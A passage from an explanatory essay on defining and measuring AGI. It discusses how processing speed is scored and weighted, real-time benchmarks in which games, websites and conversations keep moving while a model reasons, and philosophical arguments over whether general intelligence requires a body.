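Strictly, that geometric mean should be zero, since one of the ten scores is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing any zero with 0.000001. He considers this value small enough not to affect the results, but GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 31% with a thousandth and about 8% with a billionth. Under his measure, a system with full marks for everything except speed would get about 38% with no points for speed and about 88% with three. It is hard to believe that learning to read, write and add quickly would take a system more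 than half the way to general intelligence.

The choice of average doesn't affect which systems count as AGI under the original definition, because each of these averages reaches 100% only when every domain does. It matters when people use a lower threshold. Khoja, for example, has forecast a 50% chance that a company will release a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and in a later note on his article with Hiscott he wrote that newer models had made him more confident. A system with GPT-5's speed score would stay below 95% even if it had full marks for everything else.

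### Weighting speed by its importance

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) keeps the arithmetic mean but rejects the equal weights. He argues that a slow system "can still learn and reason over time", while one that cannot retain anything new cannot build on its experience. He would therefore give more weight to abilities central to intelligence.

Reynolds bases his weights partly on his judgement of which abilities depend on which, and partly on studies of *g*, the general factor in human intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and *g* is a statistical summary of that tendency. Fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, is closely related to *g*, while processing speed is less so. In an illustrative set of ten weights, Reynolds gives reasoning 14% and speed 6%, the lowest.

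The system with full marks in nine domains and 30% for speed would score about 96% with these weights. It would score 94% with no points for speed, so speed would matter less than it does now.

Reynolds thinks that equal weighting gives too much credit to models that can't remember, but his own weights reduce long-term storage from 10% to 7%. An otherwise perfect system with no long-term memory would get 93%, one point less than the system with no speed, and GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to about 64%. His separate measures of whether a system retains what it learns address his complaint better than the weights do. He stresses that the weights are provisional, since they rely on correlations among people and not on experiments with AI systems.

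The theory of human intelligence behind the score does not determine any of these choices. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 paper on judging claims about AGI, points out that people who propose such a score can't revise the theory's list of abilities, but they decide how to adapt the tests, weight the domains and combine the results. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a framework for interpreting AI performance, starts from the same theory but leaves processing speed out of its generality score. It counts speed, along with memory, when judging how closely a system's performance matches a human's.

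### Mental speed and intelligence in people

Mentally quick people tend to score higher on intelligence tests, but the relationship is fairly weak. In 2008 the psychologists Leah Sheppard and Philip Vernon reviewed 172 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.24 between mental speed and intelligence. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) This means that differences in speed account for about 6% of the variation in intelligence scores.

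The correlation is stronger for inspection time, at about 0.5 after statistical corrections. In the usual laboratory version, two lines appear very briefly and the participant says which was longer, taking as long as they like to answer. The experimenter shortens the display until the participant can no longer tell. The test therefore measures how quickly someone takes in information, not how quickly they respond. Hendrycks and colleagues instead ask the system to choose quickly, so a system that could pass the laboratory test might fail theirs because of a slow connection.

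Speed also changes with age differently from other abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) summarises research that puts the peak of raw processing speed at about age 18 or 19, with a decline immediately afterwards. Knowledge peaks much later. A judge of 55 is almost certainly slower at matching symbols than she was as a first-year student, but few people would conclude that she is less generally intelligent.

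Speed may matter more than this suggests. Jolakoski and colleagues mention the psychologist Timothy Salthouse, who attributes much of the mental decline of old age to slower processing. Part of his explanation is that people forget. For example, someone who does a long sum slowly in their head may lose the first result before they need it for the last step, so slowness causes mistakes as well as delay. If speed supports reasoning in this way, it belongs in a test of intelligence, even if the task used to measure it, such as crossing out letters, is unimportant in itself.

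But this argument does not carry over well to machines. A language model's earlier steps remain in its context, the text it is working from, however long the next step takes. On the children's test, GPT-5.4 had nearly perfect recall but very poor speed scores, which is consistent with this explanation. The human correlation may therefore depend on a limitation of human memory that these models don't share. Even a much stronger correlation in people would not show that a machine must be fast to be intelligent.

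### Leaving speed out, and allowing more time

Clinicians sometimes leave speed out of a person's score too. In the fourth edition of the Wechsler children's test, which Shen and colleagues imitated, the full score combines ten subtests. An alternative score, the General Ability Index, uses only the six that test verbal and perceptual reasoning, leaving out the two on processing speed and the two on working memory.

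A psychologist might use the index for a child with an attention disorder or poor pencil control. Such a child may reason very well but copy symbols slowly, and counting the copying would lower a score that parents and teachers read as a measure of intelligence. The psychologist still reports the speed score, because it helps explain why the child doesn't finish worksheets. Speed can still affect the index, because children can earn bonus points for arranging blocks quickly.

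Schools make a similar judgement when they give some pupils extra time in examinations, often 25% or 50% more. They assume that the examination is meant to measure something other than speed, such as knowledge of history, and that a pupil with dyslexia needs longer to show it. In the terms used for AGI, they treat the time limit as part of the testing arrangements, not the ability. That assumption would be wrong for a typing test. It is also less certain than it seems for a history examination, because pupils without disabilities often do better with extra time too, which suggests that the ordinary limit was holding them back.

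An examiner could apply the same reasoning to GPT-5. If it takes forty seconds to sketch a dinosaur when the limit is thirty, its slowness is weak evidence about its intelligence, and a school would allow a pupil about a quarter or a half more time. But no school would allow a pupil a thousand times as long. Extra time corrects for moderate slowness, so it supports relaxing the time limits in the speed domain but not ignoring time altogether.

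Speed should be included in the profile of a system's abilities, which Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing alongside the total score. Disqualifying a system for slowness alone is harder to justify, especially when it is only slightly too slow at a minor task such as closing browser tabs.

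## Tests in which the world keeps moving while the system thinks

The timed tasks in an intelligence test do not change while the test-taker thinks. An arrow keeps pointing left until somebody presses L, so a slow answer can still be right. Traffic, auctions and conversations keep changing, so a decision that was right when the thinking began can be wrong by the time it ends. Researchers have recently built several tests that change in this way, and some of them help to distinguish a system that runs on a slow computer from one that has a poor sense of time.

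### Three clocks

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, set AI models 50 tasks, 30 on imitation websites and 20 in games. In one task the model has to win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600. In another it has to steer a snake to five apples. The model gets a screenshot once a second, along with a list of the things it can click on, and answers with a single action. The tasks can run under three clocks:

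- Under the wall clock, the website or game runs in real time while the model thinks. An action can be late because of long deliberation, a busy server or a slow network, and the result is the same.
- Under the paused clock, everything freezes until the model acts. Thinking costs nothing, so the score depends only on whether the model chooses good actions.
- Under the token clock, the environment advances by a fixed amount for each token (unit of text) the model generates, however long the computer really takes. This isolates how sensibly the model spends its thinking.

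If a model generates *n* tokens before it acts, the delay on the token clock is

$$\Delta t = \frac{n}{Bf}$$

simulated seconds, where *B* is the number of tokens that fit between two screenshots and *f* is the number of screenshots per simulated second. Tang and colleagues mostly set *B* to 64 and *f* to 1, so 64 tokens cost one second. That is enough for an action and a sentence or two of reasoning.

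One slow move shows how the clocks differ. Gemini 3.8 Flash had ten seconds to make a move in Gomoku, a board game won by getting five stones in a row. Its reasoning mentioned the deadline, but it kept rechecking coordinates and generated 1,501 tokens. The game was running on the wall clock, and the move arrived after 12.52 seconds, too late to count. The token clock, which counts 64 tokens as one simulated second, would have recorded about 23.5 seconds, because the servers generated tokens about twice as fast as that clock assumes.

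The token clock has its own drawbacks. Sixty-four tokens a second is a realistic speed for a language model, but choosing another rate would give different scores. Larger models also do more computation per token, and models divide text into tokens differently. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, used a token clock earlier and warn that comparing different models on it may be unfair. It is safer for comparing scores from the same model.

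### What the clocks cost each model

GPT-6 Astra did best of the 12 models on the wall clock, completing 44% of the tasks in its best run and about 43% on average. Only one other model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged more than 20%. Tang and colleagues then ran six of the models under all three clocks, set to low or high reasoning effort. The results for two of them are below (the wall-clock figures come from a single run).

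| Model and effort | Paused clock | Token clock | Wall clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | 62% | 44% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 60% | 54% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 70% | 34% | 24% |

Claude at high effort loses 40 points under a token clock, which advances as the model generates tokens, and another 16 under a wall clock, which measures real time on actual servers. Most of its loss therefore comes from the length of its reasoning. Gemini at low effort loses only 6 points under the token clock and a further 26 under the wall clock, so most of its loss comes from slow servers. This breakdown is rough, because the wall clock also includes the time a model takes to process a screenshot, which the token clock leaves out.

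GPT-6 Astra was not among the six, so it is unclear how many of its remaining failures are due to time. Some probably aren't, because even with the clock paused, Claude and Gemini failed 30% of the tasks at their best.

More reasoning helped all six models on the paused clock. Tang and colleagues call its effect under time pressure mixed, and on the token clock it was. Claude fell from 44% to 30% with high effort, while Kimi K3 rose from 24% to 36%. But "mixed" seems too generous for the wall-clock results. Their example of an improvement, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, rose from 6% to 8%, a difference of one task, but did slightly worse at high effort over all three wall-clock runs. Of the nine models with both settings, six had a lower average at high effort, and the other three gained less than one and a half points. The best argument for high effort is that it made Astra more consistent. Astra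 completed 36% of tasks in all three attempts at high effort, compared with 30% at low.

Tang and colleagues also had an AI judge sort 2,326 failures on the wall clock by their main cause. It put 41% of them down to poor handling of time:

- In 19% the model thought for too long.
- In 13% it acted when it should have waited, or waited when it should have acted.
- In 9% it lost track of a change.

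One model had to stop customers from booking two cancelled cruises. It closed both, but an update reopened one. The model received a screen showing this, waited ten seconds and moved on. In a driving game, Astra saw a gap in the road with clear pavement to its right, chose to wait for a second, and crashed. The judge was a copy of Astra, so these percentages should be treated with some caution, but it isn't clear that a faster server would have prevented either mistake.

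### People on the same tasks

Tang and colleagues recruited 27 people online, and five of them attempted each task with a mouse and keyboard. The people completed 72.0% of the games, compared with 31.7% for the best AI agent, but only 7.3% of the web tasks, compared with 52.2% for Astra.

In games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds per action. Part of this gap comes from the test itself, which allows an agent one action per screenshot, so even an instant model could act only once a second. On the websites, the problem apparently came from the rules. Participants could read the instructions for as long as they liked beforehand, but they saw the website only when the clock started, and most had presumably never done a task like closing a batch of cruise bookings.

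These results make it hard to say what counts as "human level". When results are weighted by the number of tasks, people completed about 33% of the benchmark, so Astra, at about 43%, is above the human average. But if the benchmark had 20 web tasks and 30 games instead of 30 web tasks and 20 games, the same people would average about 46% and Astra no more than 40%. Anyone who sets a human-level bar for real-time work therefore has to justify the mix of tasks as well as the time limit.

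The choice of people to compare against matters just as much. "Levels of AGI" would compare the agents with skilled adults, such as experienced booking clerks, who would surely do better than 7.3%. The people Astra beat on the websites were beginners. The games are a better guide to what ordinary people can do without training, and the agents are far behind people on those.

### A slow coach for a fast player

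*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RealtimeBench, a separate benchmark with almost the same name. Researchers at Peking University and Samsung built it from six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. Models read a text description of the game and choose from a list of legal actions. While a model is deciding, its last action continues, so Mario may keep running towards an enemy. Scores run from 0 to 100, where 100 means reaching a reference target, such as 85 pieces of food in Snake.

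GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, took about 19 seconds per response. Jev, a "decision model" that scores the available options without writing out its reasoning, took about half a second. With the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol beat Jev in five of the six game types. With the games running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 and Jev averaged 13.51. GPT-6.1-sol's score in live Snake equals roughly one piece of food per ten games.

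Speed alone did not earn the fast models high scores either. The highest average among them was 16.62, from the larger version of a model called StartLux, which took 0.82 seconds to respond. The smaller version responded in 0.28 seconds and scored 12.22. When both versions are fast enough to take part, better decisions seem to outweigh the extra half second.

Pan and colleagues then used the slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, to write short instructions for the fast one, Jev. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol analyzes Jev's failures and tests other moves from saved positions with the game paused. An instruction might be to release the jump button before jumping again. Jev tries out drafts at full speed, and GPT-6.1-sol revises them. Pan and colleagues adopt a set of instructions only if it raises Jev's score on separate validation tasks. Jev plays the real games alone.

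After two rounds, Jev's average score had risen from 13.51 to 24.19, and it had improved at all six types of game. The practice was essential to this gain. Without it, when the coach wrote its instructions after only reading about Jev's failures, Jev scored 13.08, slightly below its starting average. The instructions based on practice also doubled the smaller StartLux model's score, although most of that gain came from one game.

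Jev's network stayed the same, so these gains came from making better use of the same half second. The result should be credited to the pair, as with the slow system that writes a program to answer telephone calls. The method needs a world that can be saved and replayed, so that a coach can try forty different jumps from the same ledge. It wouldn't work in surgery, where a surgeon can't undo a cut to try a different one.

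### Thinking while acting

Wen and colleagues built an agent, AgileThinker, that plans and reacts at the same time in the games of their Real-Time Reasoning Gym. One language model plans at length, and its plan is often several moves out of date. A second receives the current state of the game and as much of the plan as has been written, then chooses a move before time runs out.

The paper compared AgileThinker with an agent that only planned and one that only reacted. As the time allowed per move shrank from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the planner's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In Snake, it worked out a good path but then crashed into a wall because the snake had kept moving while it planned. The reactive agent always moved on time, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder, because it went for the nearest food and trapped itself. AgileThinker's score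 fell only to 0.58 under time pressure and to 0.50 on the hardest games.

Wen and colleagues checked these results against real time using DeepSeek's models, the only ones they tested at length. The number of tokens predicted the running time almost perfectly, at about 0.047 seconds per token, and AgileThinker still came first in all three games. But the time pressure was light. At 8,000 tokens per move, the traffic in their road-crossing game advanced only about once every six minutes, so doing well in it is no evidence that a system could cross a real road.

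In AgileThinker, people decide in advance how much time each of the two models gets. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* describes an attempt to teach a single model to decide for itself. A model with 4 billion parameters trained on two simple games, Frogger and Snake, which kept moving while it reasoned. It received each new position immediately, even while it was still reasoning. The games updated every 1,600 tokens at the start of training and gradually sped up.

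The final test in Frogger was a task that the model had not trained on, crossing a busy road and coming back. With only 50 tokens between updates, different kinds of training led to different kinds of failure:

| Training | Hit while still thinking | Made a wrong move | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game waits for the model | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed limit on thinking per move | 0% | 76% | 24% |
| The game moves on, and gradually speeds up | 19% | 12% | 69% |

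The model trained on a game that paused while it thought never made a bad move, but it never won because it stood in the road during its long, excellent reasoning. A fixed token limit removed the delay but made the reasoning worse, because the model had to stop after the same number of tokens however dangerous the traffic was. All three versions started from the same network and ran at the same speed under the token clock, so the differences between them come from what they had learned about time.

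This is good evidence that a model can learn to judge when to stop thinking, at least in a small, simple game. The method needs an environment that its trainers can slow down, which rules out learning directly on a real road. Nobody has yet shown that the skill carries over from Frogger to other settings, such as an auction.

### Conversation

Most people face their tightest deadlines in conversation. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) puts the usual gap between speakers at about 200 milliseconds, although preparing something to say takes more than 600. People must therefore predict when the other person will finish and start preparing a reply before then.

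The average gap between turns in conversation varies. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009) reports that the average gap in each of ten languages was within 250 milliseconds of the overall mean. The review *Human turn-taking development* mentions a later study of 24 languages in which the average gap was 59 milliseconds.

Older voice assistants waited for silence before answering, so even a brief pause could make them interrupt. The newer GPT-Live can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI gives its response time as about 0.8 seconds. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) timed it from the listener's side by playing it recorded lines from a haulier negotiating a price. The median wait for an answer was 2.44 seconds.

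Both figures can be right. By GPT-Live's own timestamps, its answer started about 0.8 seconds after the caller's last word. The network and OpenAI's service added another 1.37 seconds, and the rest of the delay came from delivering and playing the sound. Distance explains little of this, since a round trip to OpenAI's servers took only about 42 milliseconds. With very simple instructions, GPT-Live typically began its answer 0.2 seconds before the caller had finished, which is at least as prompt as a person, but the caller heard nothing until 1.2 seconds after finishing.

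He, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *InteractionBench* that GPT-Live would be a worse conversationalist on faster computers. They tested whether voice systems speak and stay silent at the right moments, and GPT-Live scored 86% when its replies were timed as the user hears them. When they removed a delay of about 1.5 seconds from its timing, the score fell to 56%, because GPT-Live had often started too early and the delay had hidden this. Under their rules, a reply is a false start if it begins more than 50 milliseconds before the user's last word ends, and a system must also stay silent when the user pauses for 1.5 seconds in mid-sentence.

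Delay can be mistaken for patience in other systems too. *People Making Conversation* (2026) reports that GPT Realtime, an earlier OpenAI voice model, began talking in 5% of speakers' pauses shorter than 0.8 seconds but in 69% of those longer than 2.5 seconds. The difference arises because the model responds about a second late, after a short pause has ended but while a long one is still going on.

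The right time to reply depends on what the other person wants. A request for the time calls for an immediate answer, a hard personal question calls for a moment's thought, and a rhetorical question usually needs no answer. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, had people label what speakers wanted in thousands of recorded exchanges, then scored 11 voice systems against human timing. The best system scored 0.47 and humans scored 0.86. The systems tended to answer quickly whatever the speaker wanted, but they failed to come in early where people do, for example with an encouraging "mm-hm" while somebody is still talking.

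A mistake of this kind can cost money. Popoca Moran and colleagues also tested two systems that chain separate programs for recognising speech, composing a reply and speaking it. When the recorded haulier murmured "ok" to show he was listening, one system took it as acceptance of the price and registered a deal in 3 of 15 calls. The other did so in 2 of 15, and GPT-Live never did.

Voice systems also face the trade-off between speed and depth seen with AlphaStar, since a good answer may need more thought than a conversation allows. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes a setup much like AgileThinker, in which GPT-Live keeps the conversation going while a slower model such as Astra reasons in the background. People similarly say "let me see" while they think. Keeping the conversation going this way also requires good timing. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*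 (2026), Ultravox nearly always said something like "Let me check on that" before starting a task, and it interrupted the user 48% of the time.

### Limits on machines that were too fast

A few years ago, researchers worried that AI systems would be too fast rather than too slow. DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II and OpenAI Five played Dota 2, two video games in which acting quickly is a large advantage. Their developers wanted wins to be evidence of strategy and not merely of reflexes.

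Before a public match in August 2018, OpenAI raised OpenAI Five's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds. *Breathing for answering*, a study of how people plan their replies, puts the fastest human reactions at 100 to 200 milliseconds, so the original setting was faster than any human could react. In January 2019, DeepMind presented AlphaStar and reported an average delay of 350 milliseconds and about 280 actions a minute, fewer than the professionals it had beaten. Critics replied that, despite this average, AlphaStar made bursts of fast, perfectly accurate clicks during battles. DeepMind later limited it to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds.

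These limits are testing conditions that made it easier to see why the machines won, but removing them would not have made either machine less intelligent. Pausing the clock similarly takes speed out of the comparison for machines that are too slow, so that examiners can look at their decisions. The two cases differ somewhat, though, because a player with superhuman reflexes can still do everything a slower player can, while a player who needs 19 seconds per move can't play a live game at all.

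### What a faster computer would fix

Some of these failures come almost entirely from serving speed, meaning how fast the computers run the model and deliver its answers. The 1.37 seconds that GPT-Live's answers spend in the network and OpenAI's service are one example, and most of what Gemini loses at low effort is probably another. An engineer could reduce these delays without changing the model, and they say as little about its intelligence as a lagging connection says about a surgeon's skill. (Robots that depend on a remote server have the same problem, with worse consequences.)

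GPT-6.1-sol's live failures are harder to classify. RealtimeBench has no token clock, so its results don't separate the time the model spent on unnecessary reasoning from the time it spent waiting for a server.

Whether a model thinks for too long also depends partly on its hardware. If Gemini's servers had been about 25% faster, its 1,501 tokens would have arrived within the ten seconds. Thinking about 20% less would also have saved the move, so blaming only the servers or only the model is a little arbitrary. But Gemini knew about the deadline and did not adapt, which does reflect on its judgement. People who are slow at Gomoku learn to stop checking and put a stone down. Showing a model the time may not be enough to teach it this, since *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can control their own running time, notes that agents keep failing even with timestamps.

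The remaining errors are mistakes about when to act, and faster computers would not fix them. Astra chose to wait in front of a gap in the road, two voice systems mistook a murmur for agreement to a deal, and GPT-Live would interrupt more often if its answers arrived sooner. Most adults avoid such mistakes without much effort, so they count against a claim to human breadth in a way that a slow server does not.

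## Whether general intelligence requires a body

None of the timed websites, games and telephone calls required an AI system to pick anything up. Some people think such tests miss something essential, because in their view general intelligence requires embodiment. They can mean at least four different things by this:

- The system must have a body now.
- It must be able to control a body, whether or not the body is its own.
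- It must have learned about the world through a body.
- It must reason well about physical situations, such as whether a wardrobe will go up a staircase.

A dispatcher at a removal firm can work out from measurements that a wardrobe won't fit in a house the dispatcher has never seen. A robot vacuum cleaner has a body but can't do this. Having a body is therefore different from being able to reason about physical objects, and evidence that general intelligence requires one may not show that it requires the other. Arguments about embodiment often move from a modest claim to a much stronger one.

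### Harnad's Total Turing Test

*Other Bodies, Other Minds* (Harnad, 1991) argues that Turing's typed conversation tests only a small part of what people can do, since people also recognise, handle and describe real objects. Harnad, a cognitive scientist, therefore proposes a Total Turing Test, in which a robot must do everything that people can do among objects and other people, so well that nobody can tell the difference. The robot doesn't have to look human, because Harnad thought that audiences who loved the robots in *Star Wars* would no longer reject one for having a metal face.

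He demands the whole range of human behaviour because many different mechanisms might produce a good chess player, but far fewer could produce something that plays chess, fries an egg and comforts a friend. Similarly, a physicist who had to explain only some motions of some objects could invent any number of wrong laws that fit them. This is a good reason if the aim is to explain the human mind. It matters less if the aim is only to know whether a machine is generally intelligent, because a machine could be intelligent without working as people do.

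Harnad also thinks that the robot test escapes Searle's Chinese Room argument. If Searle took the place of a seeing robot's program and worked only on the signals from its cameras, he would not be doing everything the robot does. If he looked at the objects himself, he would see them. This argument counts against machines without bodies only if Searle was right about them.

The Total Turing Test, which adds physical tasks to the typed conversation, may be too hard to be useful. Robert French argues in *Peeking behind the screen* that, if the judges are rigorous, even the typed test could be passed only by something with a human life and a body nearly identical to ours. He doesn't conclude that intelligence requires such a body. He compares the test to one that certifies people as strong if they can lift an enormous rock. Lifting it would prove that someone is strong, but the rock is too heavy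 for even strong people to lift.

In a later paper, *Does Mind Piggyback on Robotic and Symbolic Capacity?*, Harnad defends the robot test as a compromise. He thinks the typed test is too weak, while a test that also required matching neurons would be too strict, because nobody knows which details of the brain matter. He adds that people already judge one another's minds by how they act in the physical world, as the robot test does. But people also judge minds by letter and telephone, and Harnad accepts that a pen friend's letters may be enough to convince us that she has a mind.

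### Words that lead only to other words

Harnad's deeper argument is about someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition consists of more words she doesn't know. She can learn the language only if she finds out what some of the words refer to without using the dictionary, for example by having someone point at a horse and say the word for it. Harnad calls this the symbol grounding problem, and he thinks a machine that has only processed text faces it too.

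In 1991 he expected the problem to show in conversation. He wrote that it was hard to imagine a machine chatting coherently about the world "till doomsday" if all it knew was "hearsay". He pointed out that many animals can move about and handle things without language, while no known species has language without those abilities. He therefore suspected that a machine would need robotic abilities to pass even the typed test, though the judges might never see it use them.

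Language models have made that prediction look doubtful. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, admits that ChatGPT performs surprisingly well but denies that it understands anything. He distinguishes direct grounding, which comes from sensing and acting, from indirect grounding, which comes from descriptions. A child who knows horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from one sentence in a book, and only the child needs the earlier experience. Harnad thinks a language model is like the book. It can teach people new words, but more text will never connect its own words to the things they refer to. He suggests that it does so well anyway because of patterns in language that appear only in huge collections of text.

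The missing experience was originally supposed to limit what a machine could say. This reply saves the argument by changing its conclusion, so that a machine can say nearly everything and still lack understanding. Harnad may be right about understanding, but most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do. Anyone who uses his argument against a claim of AGI therefore has to find tasks that the system fails because its words are ungrounded.

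### Skills, reflexes and scarcity

Others have argued that the body matters for reasons largely unrelated to the meanings of words. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) summarises the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that intelligence is situated in the world, not in theorems, and develops through an agent's interaction with its surroundings. Agents built on this principle have no internal model of the world and respond directly to what their sensors pick up.

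The usual objection to purely reactive agents is that they can cope only with situations their designers foresaw. Many researchers therefore combined quick reactions with planning, an approach used much later in AgileThinker for games. The objection shows that reflexes are not enough for intelligence, but Brooks could still be right that a system has to learn by interacting with something. A body is one way to do that, but a coding agent also interacts with its surroundings when it runs a program, reads the error message and tries again.

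The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that AI lacked the practical know-how that people have through their bodies. A cyclist can't write down everything she does to stay upright, so a programmer could not give a machine her skill as a list of facts. This was a strong argument against programs made of explicit rules, but it is less clear that it applies to neural networks, which also learn much that nobody has written down as a rule. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, cites evidence that researchers can adapt a text-only model's internal representations to control a body with only brief extra training. If so, knowing about an action and knowing how to do it may be more closely related in these models than in people.

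Another argument starts from the limits of the human body. Bakshi (2026), a lawyer in New Delhi, points out in *What General Intelligence Requires* that scarce calories limited brain size, the brain's energy use shaped attention and memory, and the danger of injury led people to plan. Bakshi also cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients, who could still reason logically but made bad decisions after losing access to certain bodily signals.

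This explains how people came to think as they do, but it doesn't show that every general intelligence must develop in the same way. Damasio's patients could still move their bodies but had lost a kind of feedback that human brains rely on, and a machine might get a comparable warning from another source. A system without a body can also face scarcity. For example, a model with only 64 tokens to use before a snake hits the wall has to ration them. Bakshi concedes that the claim that a disembodied system can't be generally intelligent "goes beyond the available evidence". He defends the weaker view that bodily experience provides ways of thinking that language alone cannot.

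### Thinking without senses

Chalmers takes the opposite side by asking whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has no mental images and has never been able to sense anything, including its own body. The philosopher Avicenna came close to this idea in the eleventh century when he imagined a man created fully grown, floating in the air, unable to see anything or feel his own limbs. Avicenna thought the man would still know that he existed.

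To Chalmers, it seems easy to conceive of a machine without senses that judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. He holds that something we can conceive of is possible unless there is a particular reason to think it isn't. He looks for such a reason in theories that tie thought to the senses, the body or the environment. In each case he finds it plausible that some thoughts depend on these things, as a full grasp of redness probably depends on colour vision, but not that all thoughts do. Grasping the number two, for example, doesn't seem to require any sense.

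Thinking without senses may not be possible even if we can conceive of it, since science might discover that thinking has a hidden nature that ties it to the senses. Chalmers sees no good candidate for such a discovery but calls his own arguments "far from conclusive". He also thinks that a human born without any senses would very probably never learn to think. His conclusion that a thinker without senses could exist doesn't cover how anyone could produce one.

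Even if he is right, a machine that thinks only about prime numbers has very narrow intelligence. The argument becomes more relevant to AGI when he lets the pure thinker read and write. It could then learn about water or Barack Obama much as people learn about cities they have never visited, but its grasp of redness, pain or dancing would still be second-hand. This would matter more for choosing paint colours than for correcting an article about paint.

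There is some evidence about how much the senses add. OpenAI gave standard examinations to two versions of GPT-4, one text-only and one that also processed images, and Chalmers notes that they usually got equal or very similar marks. He also cites studies by the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and colleagues, in which text-only models arranged colours and spatial directions internally in nearly the same pattern as models trained on images. But a written test such as a law examination is a poor measure of what sight adds, and a physical task such as loading a dishwasher might show a larger difference.

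### What two definitions keep and what they drop

A good reason not to require physical skill for AGI is that people remain generally intelligent when they lose their physical abilities. In explaining why they don't require it, Morris and colleagues remark that machines' physical abilities lag behind their other abilities. That lag can't justify leaving physical tasks out, because the same reasoning would excuse a machine from anything it did badly. Even if developers needed robots to build AGI, the finished system could still qualify without a body.

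Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skill and touch but keep a good deal of physical reasoning. In their sample questions, the system must say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, whether the events in a video are physically possible, which path a zip should follow to close a suitcase, and whether the refrigerator is to the left or right of someone facing the kitchen window. They also ask the system to draw as many circles as it can in 20 seconds with a virtual mouse. The mouse pointer is a very simple body, because it has a position and moves, and the system has to watch where it goes.

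Hendrycks and colleagues separate the mind from its equipment. This works for strength or a steady hand, but less well for catching a ball, where most of the difficulty lies in predicting the ball's path and moving in time. They do count physical tasks in their definition of "Replacement AI", a separate term for AI that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. An economist who wants to know when machines will replace plumbers should therefore use that definition, not the AGI score.

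### Four hard cases

| Case | Has a body | Can control one | Learned through one | Reasons about physical situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult who has become almost completely paralysed | Yes | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Remote worker | Yes | Yes, but the employer never sees it | Yes | Yes |
| AI system that directs robots | Only on loan | Yes | Little or not at all | Partly |
| Model trained only on text | No | No | Only through other people's accounts | Partly |

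The paralysed adult is the clearest evidence that general intelligence doesn't require control of a body. Harnad considers a similar objection about blind people and answers that scientists should model the normal case before its pathologies. That is reasonable advice about the order of research, but it doesn't justify calling a machine unintelligent because it has the same limitation as an intelligent person. He also doubts that a mind could survive without any senses, which may well be true of people, but the paralysed adult still has her senses.

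She learned through her body before she lost the use of it, so her case doesn't refute the claim about learning. Children with spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, are a better test. Some never crawl or walk, but their intelligence is usually normal. Learning therefore doesn't seem to require much movement. These children can still see, hear and feel, so their case leaves open whether a learner needs senses.

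A person can do a great deal of work without being physically present. An accountant may work for a company for ten years without meeting anyone there in person, and Amodei's definition of powerful AI gives a machine the same interfaces she has. But her work can't show that bodies are unnecessary, because she has had one all her life and may constantly draw on that experience. When a client claims to have stored forty tonnes of gravel in a garden shed, she knows at once that something is wrong with the invoice. A machine in her job would also need to notice this, whether or not it had learned about gravel through physical experience.

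The requirement to have a body is hard to apply to a system that directs robots it doesn't inhabit. Such a system might control a robot arm in the morning, three delivery carts at noon and nothing in the evening. It would be odd to say that it becomes less intelligent in the evening, just as a crane operator doesn't become less skilled when she leaves the cab. For physical tasks, the relevant criterion is whether the system can use a body when somebody connects one.

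A model trained only on text is the strongest challenge to the claim about learning. If it can explain how to pack a suitcase, it apparently didn't need hands to learn how, although the people who wrote its training text had them. Its success therefore shows at most that a system can use what other people learned through their bodies, not that it could have learned without anyone's bodily experience. This refutes the claim that every generally intelligent system must have learned through its own body, provided that the secondhand knowledge is good enough for the full range of human tasks. Whether it is good enough is an empirical question, and recent work with robots provides some of the evidence.

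### Making coffee in a simulated kitchen

Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to find the kitchen, recognise the coffee maker, guess where the owner keeps the filters, and carry water without spilling it. A machine could fail at any of these. An examiner could separate them by letting the system watch through a phone camera and direct a teenager who has never made coffee. If the coffee turned out well, the system would have shown physical reasoning without controlling a body. If a robot then failed in the same kitchen, the examiner would look for the problem in its perception and movement.

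Robots are not yet close to passing the original version, at least in simulation. *RoboCasa365* (2026) introduces a large set of simulated kitchen tasks. Even after pretraining and further training on the target tasks, its best model prepared coffee successfully no more than 30% of the time. It often failed because it didn't put the mug in the right place under the machine. The same model succeeded at sorting bottles for recycling 87% of the time. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) reports official results for a different system, with 30 attempts per task. That system moved objects from the sink to the counter in 97% of attempts, set up the coffee mug in 17%, and never managed to fetch toasted bread.

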